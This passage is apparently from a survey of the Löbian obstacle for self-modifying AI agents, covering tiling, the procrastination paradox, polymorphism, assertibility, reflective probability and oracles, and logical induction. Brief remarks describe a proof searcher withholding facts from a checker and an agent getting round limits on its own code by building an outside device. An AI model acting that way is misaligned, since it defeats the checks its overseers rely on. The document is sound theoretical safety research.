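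The division also stops being safe when the agent reasons with probabilities. Suppose the agent accepts any bet with an expected payout of at least $20. A bet on a fair coin that pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails has an expected payout of $30, so the agent accepts it. If the searcher knows that the coin has already landed on tails, the bet is worth only $10, but the searcher can withhold this fact, and the checker would find no error in the calculation. Withholding a fact can't do this damage in logic, because a new fact never invalidates a proof.

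### Could the parent require only that the successor follow the same rule?

The parent might verify only that the successor will never act without a proof in T and will never build anything that lacks this restriction. It can prove this from the successor's code, without verifying the outcomes of the successor's actions. If T is sound, every agent in the resulting chain is harmless.

However, the parent's own rule requires it to prove that building the successor leads to D or G, and it can't infer this from the restriction without assuming that T is sound. So the rule has to change. One attempt is to replace "safe" with a more permissive condition, OK, which an action meets if it is safe or if T proves that the action is OK:

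OK(a) ↔ Safe(a) ∨ □OK(a)

Such a condition exists by the diagonal lemma. It is meant to let the parent accept the successor's proofs without having to conclude that the actions are safe, while ensuring that each chain of approvals eventually leads back to a proof of safety.

This rule doesn't work because it would let an agent take any action. The right-to-left direction of the equivalence gives □OK(a) → OK(a) for every action a. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves OK(a) for every a, including writing 3 and 5 to the registers. Henkin's sentence is provable for the same reason.

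A more careful version requires actions on the outside world to be safe in the original sense, but requires changes to the agent's own code only to lead to an agent whose every action is provably OK. If T is sound, it now can't prove that writing 3 and 5 is OK, because that is an action on the outside world and must itself be safe. The parent can still approve a successor that uses T, since it only has to verify that the successor takes only actions that are provably OK.

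Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reject this solution because it requires a sharp boundary between the agent and the world. But attaching a new processor to the agent, for example, turns part of the world into part of the agent. The agent could also get around any limit on changes to its own code by building an outside device to make the changes. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, likewise start from the view that models in which the agent is part of its environment fit the real world better. These are also the models in which self-reference causes problems.

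The objection to a boundary is weaker for a program with few ways to affect anything. If a program can only write to two registers and edit one file of its own code, its designer can say exactly which actions are internal. This is much harder for a program that can order hardware or start other programs on remote computers.

### Could the parent trust its theory without proof?

An agent already shows some trust in T by acting on the proofs it finds. *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* argues that an agent has to believe its logic is consistent for soundness to be possible, and that it may hold this belief *about* the logic without deriving it *in* the logic. An agent with such a belief would expect the conclusion of any proof it came across in its logic L to hold in its environment, no matter who had written the proof. It could then delegate the search for proofs to a more powerful subordinate.

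One reply to this proposal is that it only produces a new system, L′, which includes the belief that L is sound but not the belief that L′ is sound. If the belief that L is sound affects what the agent does, the agent acts on conclusions that L alone does not support, so we have to count that belief among its axioms to predict its behaviour. If L is PA, the agent in effect uses PA₁.

The agent can therefore approve a successor that uses PA, but not one that shares all of its beliefs, including the belief that PA is sound. A successor without this belief can't approve another successor that uses PA, so the proposal makes the chain of successors one step longer. If we extend the belief to cover reasoning that uses the belief itself, the agent's theory becomes inconsistent.

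The proposal describes what people do. A mathematician who uses PA usually trusts it without proof, and can reasonably trust a computer that uses it too. But a mathematician can leave their other beliefs vague, whereas the agent in the model is a program, so another program can list everything it would ever accept.

### What Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want from a solution

The paper sets out four desiderata for agents of this kind. The first, indefinite tiling, is that an agent should be able to build a successor, which can build another, and so on forever, without their theories falling below some minimum strength. The chain from PA₅ down to PA fails this test.

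The second is coherent general belief. If an agent believes that it can prove φ(n) for every number n, it should also believe that φ(n) holds for every n. Goodstein sequences show that PA does not meet this requirement. It would be strange for a person to say, "For any number you name, I will come to believe that its Goodstein sequence ends, but I don't believe that all Goodstein sequences end."

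No consistent theory T of this kind can satisfy the second requirement for every formula. For any sentence φ, T can prove that, for every n, it can prove "if n encodes a proof of φ, then φ". If T could always move from "T can prove this for every n" to "this holds for every n", it would therefore prove its own soundness schema. So a solution has to provide coherent general belief for the statements that matter to the agent, but not for some others.

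The third is trust in oneself. An agent should expect the conclusions it will reach later to be true. Otherwise, it has no good reason to spend time reaching them. The schema □φ → φ is the most direct way to write this down, but Löb's theorem rules it out. A solution needs a weaker form of trust that is still strong enough for the parent's argument.

The fourth is equal trust in an outside copy. Suppose an agent gets a message from a machine it knows to be its exact copy. The copy reports that it has proved a certain action safe, but doesn't include the proof. If the agent would have acted on the same proof in its own memory, it should give the copy's result the same weight. Otherwise, its beliefs and decisions would depend on which hardware did the reasoning.

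PA supports equal trust in itself and a copy, but only because it doesn't prove the soundness schema for either. The difficulty is to make this trust both equal and sufficient. *Vingean Reflection*, a later survey of open problems, still includes this kind of self-trust, though it also describes methods that overcome the obstacle in a technical sense.

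## Repairs that stay within logic

The parent in the 2013 model can't approve its successor because it can't prove that the successor's theorems are true. One could give the parent an axiom that they are true, but if both agents use the same theory, the axiom makes that theory inconsistent. Even a simple task can show how such an agent would go wrong.

### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent wants a certain button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. The outcome is worth 1 if the button is ever pressed and 0 if it never is. In the version by Fallenstein and Soares, the agent presses by default and waits only if it can prove, in its theory T, that waiting is at least as good. It reasons as follows:

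1. At the next step I will either press or wait.
2. If I press, the outcome is worth 1.
3. If I wait, I will have found a proof in T that waiting is worth at least 1.
4. Whatever T proves is true, so in that case the outcome is also worth 1.
5. Waiting now is therefore as good as pressing now.

The agent therefore waits. Because the same argument applies at every later step, it waits forever and the outcome is worth 0, a problem called the procrastination paradox.

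Line 4 is the soundness schema for T. If T is an ordinary theory such as ZFC (the set theory ZF plus the axiom of choice), the agent can't prove line 4, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as what solves the paradox in ZFC. They also point out that the informal argument only requires the agent to trust its later reasoning enough, whether or not it uses formal proofs.

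A deadline removes the problem. If the button has to be pressed by step 100, the agent at step 100 must press it, and earlier agents can safely leave it to that agent. Without a deadline, each agent relies on a later one, and there is no last agent. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates this with a parable about a theorem that infinitely many mathematicians have "proved", each by citing their thesis advisor's proof.

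An agent cannot avoid the paradox by using a different theory at each step. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports the relevant theorem, by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves that the next one is sound, all of them have only nonstandard models, so each proves something false about the ordinary numbers.

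The button example gives a short proof of this for any series of theories that a program can list. Suppose agent n uses the theory Tₙ and presses the button unless Tₙ proves that some later agent presses it. Then Tₙ can prove that some agent after n presses the button, because agent n + 1 either presses it or doesn't. If it doesn't, Tₙ₊₁ must have proved that an agent after n + 1 does, and this is true because Tₙ₊₁ is sound. The same argument holds for every n, so no agent presses the button, and every theory has proved a false statement.

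### An endless series of theories

The chain that started with PA₅ ended because each successor used a theory with a smaller number. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered a series with increasing numbers. Let Tₙ be PA plus the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. An agent that uses T₀ can then approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₂, and so on without end.

This definition is circular, since T₀ depends on T₁, which depends on T₂. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof that exactly one series satisfies the definition. Unfortunately, every theory in this series is inconsistent. Let I be the statement "every Tₙ is inconsistent".

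1. Suppose PA proves I. Since Tₙ contains PA, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. By its own axioms, Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. So Tₙ is inconsistent.
3. This holds for every n, so I is true.
4. PA can go through lines 1 to 3 itself, so PA ⊢ □I → I.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves I.

Since PA does prove I, lines 1 and 2 show that every Tₙ really is inconsistent.

In line 4, PA has to know for all n at once that Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁. We can prevent this with a condition that PA can check for each number but can't prove for all numbers. Let ψ(n) be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", and let the axioms of Tₙ be those of PA and all sentences of the form

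ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ)

where □ₙ₊₁ stands for provability in Tₙ₊₁. If ZF is consistent, PA can verify ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, so each Tₙ still proves the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. But PA can't prove ∀n ψ(n), which states that ZF is consistent, so line 4 fails.

The new theories are consistent if ZF is. The proof works in ZF and assumes that ZF is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n that codes a contradiction. PA can refute ψ(n), so the extra axioms of Tₙ add nothing, and Tₙ is equivalent to PA. Tₙ₋₁ is then PA plus the soundness schema for PA, which is PA₁, and so on down to T₀, which is PAₙ. ZF proves that all of these are consistent. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent, and hence that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF would prove this and therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible if ZF is consistent.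 T₀ is therefore consistent. The rest are too, since if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent.

These theories are still unsound, as the procrastination theorem requires, because each of them proves the sentence Z, "ZF is inconsistent". Let J be "every Tₙ proves Z", and suppose PA proves J. Then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves Z. If ψ(n) is true, Z follows from Tₙ's axiom. If ψ(n) is false, n codes a contradiction in ZF, so Z is true. Tₙ therefore proves Z in both cases. This argument can be formalized in PA for all n at once, so PA ⊢ □J → J, and by Löb's theorem PA proves J.

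An agent that used T₀ would be willing to wait for a button that is pressed automatically once a search finds a contradiction in ZF.

In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) credit the logician Albert Visser with a construction that uses the same condition about ZF. Like the theories above, Visser's theories prove false statements of the form "some number has property P", where a program can check whether a given number has P.

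### Trust limited to what never happens

A small change makes the series sound. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes work with Paul Christiano at a December 2013 workshop. Each theory adds just one axiom to PA:

ψ(n) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent

These theories are consistent by the same argument as before. This time they are also sound, because the only new axiom of Tₙ is true if Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

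Consistency is a weaker guarantee than soundness, but it is enough to ensure that any statement of the form "no number has property P" that Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. If such a statement is false, some number is a counterexample. PA can prove that this number has property P, so Tₙ₊₁, which contains PA, refutes the statement. A consistent Tₙ₊₁ therefore can't prove it. This argument can be carried out in Tₙ, so Tₙ proves that every statement of this form provable in Tₙ₊₁ is true.

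"The pressure in the plant never exceeds the limit" is such a statement if a program can calculate the pressure at each step. Fallenstein's example is the goal of not destroying the world. An agent with a goal of this kind can approve an endless chain of successors using only true axioms. But "someone eventually presses the button" has a different form. An agent in this series can't rely on its successor's proofs to justify leaving the button to the successor, so it presses the button itself.

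Each theory is still weaker than the one before, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ doesn't prove its own consistency. But the ordinals that measure the theories' strength can't decrease forever, so from some point on, all the theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectures that every theory in the series has the ordinal of PA.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that compare total rewards. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less, with weights such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. "Plan A earns at least as much as plan B" then means that, for any two time limits, what A earns up to the first limit plus the most it could earn afterwards is at least what B earns up to the second. With these weights, rewards after the tenth step can add at most 1/1024. If the rewards are computable, a program can check the comparison for any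 given pair of limits, so the whole claim has the form "there is no counterexample".

The method doesn't carry over directly to Gödel machines. A Gödel machine compares a rewrite with remaining a Gödel machine, and it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine might later "prove" that the best possible plan is worth adopting, and adopt it by luck. So it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than remaining a Gödel machine.

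Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh found that a program can list an endless series of theories in which no theory proves a false statement of the form "some number has property P", and each theory proves that the next one doesn't either. "Someone eventually presses the button" can have this form. If the agents in such a series have a fixed time limit for finding proofs, one of them does press the button. Each theory proves that a later agent will press it, and this is true because some agent eventually runs out of time before finding the proof that would allow it to wait.

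But Pakhomov and Walsh also showed that the next level of trust is impossible. This level covers statements such as "from some step on, the pressure stays below the limit", which claim that there is a number for which no counterexample exists. No program can list an endless series of theories in which each theory is correct about such statements and proves that the next one is too. Łełyk and Walsh showed that some series too complicated for a program to list do have this property, depending on how one describes the series. These series are of little use to an agent, because if each agent's program writes the next agent's program, a program can list the whole chain.

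### A number the agent doesn't know

In the repairs so far, the theory changes with each successor. Fallenstein also found a way for all the agents to use the same theory, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff include in their 2013 paper under the name parametric polymorphism. (In programming, a polymorphic function works for many types of data.)

The theory T is PA with an extra symbol κ, which stands for some natural number. No axiom specifies which number it is. For every formula φ(x), T has the axiom

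κ > 0 ∧ □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)

If κ is positive and T proves a statement about κ, then the same statement is true of κ − 1. The diagonal lemma allows □, the symbol for provability, to refer to T itself.

We can prove by induction that T is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition κ > 0 is false. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything T proves is true as well. So if T proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true, which is what the axiom requires when κ is n + 1.

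An agent that uses T requires a proof that an action keeps the plant safe for κ steps, since it can't require a proof that the action is safe forever. Consider a parent that takes one step to build a successor with the same theory and the same rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is positive, the parent first checks that its own step is safe. The successor will act only on a proof in T that its action is safe for κ steps, and by the axiom such an action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Together with the parent's step, this makes κ steps. The parent can therefore approve the successor, which can approve its own successor in the same way.

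From outside T, we can also conclude that the plant is safe for any number of steps, because T is sound whatever number κ is.

The agent can't take this last step itself. If it could prove that T is sound for every value of κ, it could prove that T is consistent. It can't even prove that κ is positive, because the axiom for a contradiction would then also let it prove that T is consistent. So it has to plan for the next κ steps without being able to rule out that κ is 0. Nothing in the plant corresponds to κ, and each successor starts counting again from its own first step. Designers have a good reason to give an agent the goal of safety for κ steps, but the agent has no comparable reason to want safety for exactly that many.

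The lost step also matters when an agent gets advice. Suppose an exact copy of the agent reports that it has proved an action safe for κ steps from now. The agent can infer only that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. That isn't enough for it to act, although it would have acted if it had found the same proof itself.

### Model polymorphism and the HOL implementation

Model polymorphism applies the same idea to stronger logics, using models in place of the unknown number. Let Lₙ be the assumption that there are n nested models of the agent's logic that agree with the real world about what happens in any finite number of steps. The agent performs an action only after proving, for every n, that if Lₙ is true, the action is safe for n steps.

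If Lₙ₊₁ is true, the largest of its models contains the other n, so Lₙ holds inside it. Whatever the successor proves is true in this model, so the successor's action is safe for n steps. The parent's own step brings the total to n + 1. All the agents use the same logic and the same rule. Someone who accepts Lₙ for every n can conclude that the chain is safe for any number of steps. But these assumptions go well beyond what the agents' logic can prove.

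In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented part of this in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Their code produces proofs of statements of the form "if φ is provable in HOL, then φ". By Löb's theorem, HOL alone can't prove these in general, so Fallenstein and Kumar assumed the existence of a large cardinal, an extremely large infinite set. They used it to construct a model of HOL within HOL and showed how to ensure that φ has the same meaning inside and outside the model. With an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions, the method extends to model polymorphism.

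This work did not yet produce a self-modifying program. In a review published by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, one reviewer pointed out that the work formalises a proof system but doesn't seem to include a program within HOL that can check a given proof. A self-updating program would need such a checker because its verifier has to examine actual proofs. The reviewer considered the project high-risk and high-reward. A reply accepted this assessment and mentioned a follow-on project that Kumar was leading.

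According to the Future of Life Institute (2019), which supported that project, Kumar said his team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and better understood what a prototype agent would require. He also suggested that logical induction, which uses probabilities, could solve the problem instead.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

Gödel's second theorem applies only to theories that can prove enough about arithmetic. Since the 1990s the logician Dan Willard has studied weaker theories that do prove their own consistency. Their language uses operations such as subtraction and division, which never lead to larger numbers. For proofs in the usual sense, the theories have to give up even the statement that every number has a next number. (Willard also has versions that keep addition but prove their consistency only for a more cumbersome kind of proof.)

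This blocks the usual proof of Gödel's theorem, which requires the theory to combine proofs into longer ones. A longer proof has a larger code, and the theory can't prove that a number that large exists.

The same weakness makes the theories hard to use for agents. In Fallenstein's series, an agent could infer from the consistency of its successor's theory that the theory is right about what never happens, because every counterexample can be turned into a proof. That proof also has a larger code than the counterexample, so the argument isn't generally available in these weaker theories. A theory that can't prove that every step has a next step is also a poor basis for reasoning about a plant that should run indefinitely.

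### Acting on what is assertible

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Nik Weaver keeps all of PA and changes what an agent has to prove before it acts. He adds a predicate for "A is assertible", which means that there is a perfect justification for asserting A. We can write this as W(A), for "warranted". The axioms are:

- W(A ∨ B) ↔ W(A) ∨ W(B)
- W(A ∧ B) ↔ W(A) ∧ W(B)
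- ∃n W(A(n)) → W(∃n A(n))
- W(∀n A(n)) ↔ ∀n W(A(n))
- W(A → B) → (W(A) → W(B))
- A → W(A), which Weaver calls capture

Weaver leaves out the reverse of capture, W(A) → A, which he considers circular because accepting it would mean endorsing all justifications at once, including those that use it. He also uses intuitionistic logic for statements about W, so one can't assume that such a statement is either true or false.

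These restrictions keep the liar sentence harmless. Let L be equivalent to ¬W(L), "this sentence is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by capture it is assertible. This contradiction proves ¬L, and capture then gives W(¬L). The argument stops there. If we had W(L) → L, we could infer ¬W(L) from ¬L, which would give us L and a contradiction. If we assumed that L is either assertible or not, we could prove in both cases that a contradiction is assertible.

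Let S be PA or any sound extension of it. Weaver's full theory, which we can call S_W, adds the axioms for W to S, along with an axiom that all the others are assertible. It proves a single sentence about every statement A in its language:

If S_W proves A, then A is assertible.

The proof goes through a derivation line by line. The axioms are assertible, and whatever follows from assertible statements is also assertible by the fifth axiom. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the conclusion is W(A) and not A.

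An agent can now take an action whenever it proves W(A), where A states that the action is safe. If a copy reports a proof of A, the agent can infer W(A) and act without seeing the proof. If the agent proves that A(n) is provable for every n, it can infer W(A(n)) for every n, and so W(∀n A(n)). This holds even for Goodstein sequences. The agent can also act if it has proved only "the action is safe, or it is provable that the action is safe". Without W, it couldn't infer from this that the action is safe, although either half seems to be reason enough to act.

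Weaver proves that if S is sound and A is a false statement of arithmetic, then S_W does not prove A, W(A), W(W(A)), or any statement formed by applying W more times.

With a chain of successors, however, the number of W's increases. If the successor acts on a proof of W(A), the parent can infer only W(W(A)). A parent that accepts up to five W's can approve a successor that accepts up to four, but not one that accepts five. These agents all use the same theory, unlike those in the chain from PA₅ down to PA, but their chain still ends. Letting each agent accept any number of W's doesn't help, because the parent then has no fixed limit on how many it will need.

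### Giving up introspection

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) examines the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief, where Kφ means that the agent knows φ and Bφ means that it believes φ. The proof of Löb's theorem works for any such operator that obeys the derivability conditions P1 to P3, as long as the language contains self-referential sentences. Under P1, the agent knows or believes every theorem of the logic. Under P3, called positive introspection, if the agent knows or believes something, it also knows or believes that it does.

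The most common logics obey all three conditions and also assume that knowledge is always true, or that beliefs never contradict each other. In the standard logic of belief, for example, "I don't believe a contradiction" is a theorem, so the agent believes it. If the logic also allows self-referential sentences, as Ahrenbach argues a logic for human-like agents should, then by Löb's theorem the agent believes a contradiction.

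Ahrenbach proposes two logics that drop positive introspection for both knowledge and belief. They also drop negative introspection ("if I don't know φ, I know that I don't"), which can make positive introspection derivable again. In one logic, an agent that believes φ must not believe that it fails to know φ. The other logic requires only that the agent not *know* that it fails to know φ.

Dropping positive introspection blocks Löb's proof, but a logic of knowledge with self-referential sentences is still inconsistent. Let k be the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence", so k is equivalent to ¬Kk. If the agent knew k, then k would be true, because whatever is known is true, and so the agent would not know k. Therefore the agent doesn't know k, which is what k states, so we have proved k. Since the agent knows every theorem, it knows k, which is a contradiction. This argument, known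 as the paradox of the knower, doesn't use introspection. Ahrenbach shows only that one can't derive Löb's theorem from the axioms of his logics, and those axioms don't include self-referential sentences. If we add sentences like k, as he wants, both logics become inconsistent. Belief avoids this argument because beliefs can be false.

The repair is also not available to agents whose beliefs are the theorems of a theory like PA, because for them positive introspection is P3, a fact about proofs that a designer can't remove. Even where the logics work, they don't provide the trust that a parent needs. Ahrenbach leaves out the principle that an agent believes all its beliefs amount to knowledge, because he considers it overconfident.

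### The repairs and the four desiderata

| Repair | What it gives up | Indefinite tiling | Coherent general belief | Trust in oneself | Equal trust in a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless series with the condition about ZF | Soundness: every theory proves that ZF is inconsistent | Yes | Only for proofs in the next theory | Only if the later self uses the next theory | No, unless the copy uses the next theory |
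| Endless series of sound theories | Trust in proofs that something eventually happens | Yes, for goals about what never happens | As above, for such goals | As above, for such goals | As above, for such goals |
| Parametric polymorphism | Proofs that cover more than κ steps | Yes | Only if κ > 0, which the agent can't prove | One step short | No, a copy's proof is worth one step less |
| Model polymorphism | Unconditional proofs: each relies on assumptions about large models | Yes | Only under a stronger assumption | One model short | No, a copy's proof is worth one model less |
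| Self-verifying theories | The statement that every number has a next number | Not shown | Not shown | Only belief in its own consistency | Only belief in the copy's consistency |
| Assertibility | The step from "assertible" to "true" | No, each generation adds a W | Yes, as assertible | Yes, as assertible | Yes, if the copy proves the action safe |
| Logics without introspection | Knowing or believing that one knows or believes | Not shown | Not shown | No | Not shown |

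## Probabilities for statements about oneself

The logical repairs all require an agent to prove something about its successor before it acts. An agent that can be 95% sure of a statement, instead of either proving it or having no opinion, avoids some of the limits set by Tarski's and Löb's theorems. It can assign a probability between 0 and 1 to sentences that would cause a contradiction in logic.

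### A language that describes its own probabilities

PA can't define truth for its own sentences, because of the liar sentence. But in 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can describe the probabilities of its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called this a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

Let P(φ) be the probability that an agent assigns to φ. These probabilities obey the usual laws, and every theorem has probability 1. We also add a symbol to the language, so that the agent can have beliefs about P(⌜φ⌝), its own probability for φ. The reflection principle requires that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

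if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

If the agent assigns φ a probability of 70%, it is certain that this probability lies between 69.999% and 70.001%, but it may be unsure whether the probability is exactly 70%.

To see why the principle does not extend to exact knowledge, let D be the sentence "you assign me a probability below 30%", which exists by the diagonal lemma.

- If P(D) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain that it is below 0.3. That is what D states, so P(D) would be 1.
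- If P(D) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that D is false, so P(D) would be 0.
- P(D) is therefore exactly 0.3. The agent is certain that P(D) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it gives only a 30% probability to P(D) being below 0.3.

If the agent knew that P(D) is exactly 0.3, it would know that D is false, and P(D) would be 0.

The inequalities have to be strict. A comment on *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth*, an informal explanation of the result, quotes a version whose condition is a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. If a and b both equal P(φ), this version makes the agent certain that a number lies strictly between a and a, which is impossible.

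The proof that suitable probabilities exist uses Kakutani's fixed point theorem. Call an assignment Q accurate about P if Q gives probability 1 to a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b whenever P(φ) lies between a and b. For every P there is some Q that is accurate about it, and we need a P that is accurate about itself. The theorem guarantees one if mixtures of assignments accurate about P are also accurate about P, and if accuracy survives taking limits. Accuracy survives limits because the intervals exclude their endpoints, so if P(φ) lies inside an interval, every number close enough to P(φ) does too.

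The theorem doesn't provide a method for computing P, and there can't be one. With such a method, a program could go through all sentences and, for each one, keep either the sentence or its negation, always choosing one that has a positive probability together with everything kept so far. The program would produce a consistent theory that extends PA and proves or refutes every sentence, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

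The agent also has to give positive probability to the existence of infinite "numbers". For every n, it is certain that P(D) is within 1/n of 0.3. But it gives a 30% probability to P(D) being below 0.3, and so at least 30% to the existence of some n for which the difference is more than 1/n. Only an infinite number in a nonstandard model could be such an n. The agent therefore lacks what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called coherent general belief.

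The agent also cannot believe that it obeys the reflection principle. Suppose it gave a 10% probability to the statement that its probabilities are coherent and obey the principle. The sentence "you assign me a probability below 95%" has a probability of exactly 95%, by the same argument as for D. The agent can follow this argument too, so it knows that the sentence is false if its probabilities are coherent and obey the principle. It must then give at least a 10% probability to the sentence being false and at most 90% to its being true, which contradicts the 95%.

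The same argument works for any positive probability if we choose a sentence with a high enough threshold. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a similar result for a weaker form of the principle. The result came from an attempt to have a logic assign positive probability to its own reflection principle and then become stronger by repeatedly conditioning on it.

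*How to express self-referential probability* takes a different approach, based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which some sentences are neither true nor false. Some self-referential sentences then have a range of probabilities instead of a single value, and the range can be as wide as 0 to 1. Christiano and his co-authors found Kripke's theory unsatisfying because it doesn't limit how many sentences remain undefined.

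### Reflective oracles

Two programs that try to predict each other face a similar problem. In the game of Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each program predicts the other by running it, neither ever finishes. If they could predict each other correctly, whichever was going to lose would change its choice.

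Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve this with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A program may flip coins and consult the oracle, O, and it may ask about programs that also consult O. The question O(M, p) is whether program M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. For any M that is sure to return 0 or 1, a reflective oracle answers as follows:

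- If the probability is greater than p, the answer is 1.
- If the probability is less than p, the answer is 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Now let L be a program that queries O(L, 0.5) and returns the opposite of the answer. If L returned 1 more than half the time, the oracle would always answer 1, and L would always return 0. If L returned 1 less than half the time, the oracle would always answer 0, and L would always return 1. So the oracle must answer 0 or 1 with equal probability. With a threshold of 0.3, the oracle would answer 0 with probability 0.3, and L would return 1 with probability 0.3, just as D has a probability of 30%.

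An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose action 0 earns it $20 and action 1 earns $15, and count these as utilities of 1 and 0.75. Let E be a program that returns 1 with probability

(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2

Here this is 0.375. The agent asks O(E, 0.5) and takes the action whose number it receives. Since 0.375 is below 0.5, the answer is 0, and the agent gets $20.

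The method also works when the outcome depends on other agents that consult the same oracle. In Matching Pennies, if the second player chose heads more than half the time, the oracle's answers would lead the first player to choose heads every time, and the second player would then always choose tails. The only consistent result is that each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Every Nash equilibrium also arises from some reflective oracle.

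Reflective oracles exist, again by Kakutani's theorem, and again they are not computable. If a coin-flipping program could do the oracle's job, a second program could calculate how likely the oracle is to answer 1 to a question about the second program, and then do the opposite of the likelier answer. Parts of an oracle are computable, however. Given a finite list of questions about programs that ask a limited number of questions, all from the list, one can construct a game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers.

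*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles for players who learn about one another as they play. Each player starts by assigning a nonzero probability to the strategies the others actually use, and their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Some reflective oracles, but not all, are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that approach the oracle's behaviour but can't tell when they are close. The paper concedes that its crucial assumption, that all players use the same oracle, is hard to justify. Different oracles can lead to different equilibria, so two agents that don't share an oracle might each prepare for an equilibrium that the other isn't playing.

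A parent with a reflective oracle could evaluate a successor with the same oracle by making a single query. But this sidesteps the problem that Deep Blue's programmers had, since the oracle does all the successor's computation in advance. Reflective oracles show that agents can model others of their own kind without contradiction, but not how an agent with limited computing power can trust one that has thought for longer.

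### Prices for mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The program deals with questions that one could settle by thinking longer, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about such questions, because a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If the digit is a 7, the axioms imply that it is, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

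Garrabrant and colleagues replace coherence with the requirement that nobody can make unlimited money from the reasoner's mistakes. They treat its probabilities as prices, so on day n a share of φ costs Pₙ(φ) dollars. The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process publishes theorems, and on day n it might publish every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

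For each day, a trader specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at that day's prices. The trader must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time needed to write down the orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Its orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price crosses a threshold.

We have to value a trader's holdings before anyone knows which sentences are true, so we consider every way of labeling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the published theorems true. In each of these "worlds", the trader's cash and shares have a total value. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days and worlds, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

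For example, suppose "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and its proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share each day is never down more than $4.50, and from day 10 on makes 50 cents a day without risk. A market with this price is therefore not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, they are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only when someone proved the sentence, the market would predict provability. Valuing shares in worlds allows even unprovable sentences to have positive probabilities, and makes the probabilities of φ and ¬φ sum to 1 in the limit.

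### How to set prices that nobody can exploit

The program lists all the efficiently computable traders and adds one each day. It limits each trader's losses to a budget of b dollars, for b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and combines all these limited traders into one large trader, giving the kth trader with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The large trader can never lose more than $2 in total, and it exploits the market if any trader on the list does.

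On day n, the program looks for prices at which the large trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The gains over all days then add up to less than $1, so the large trader doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

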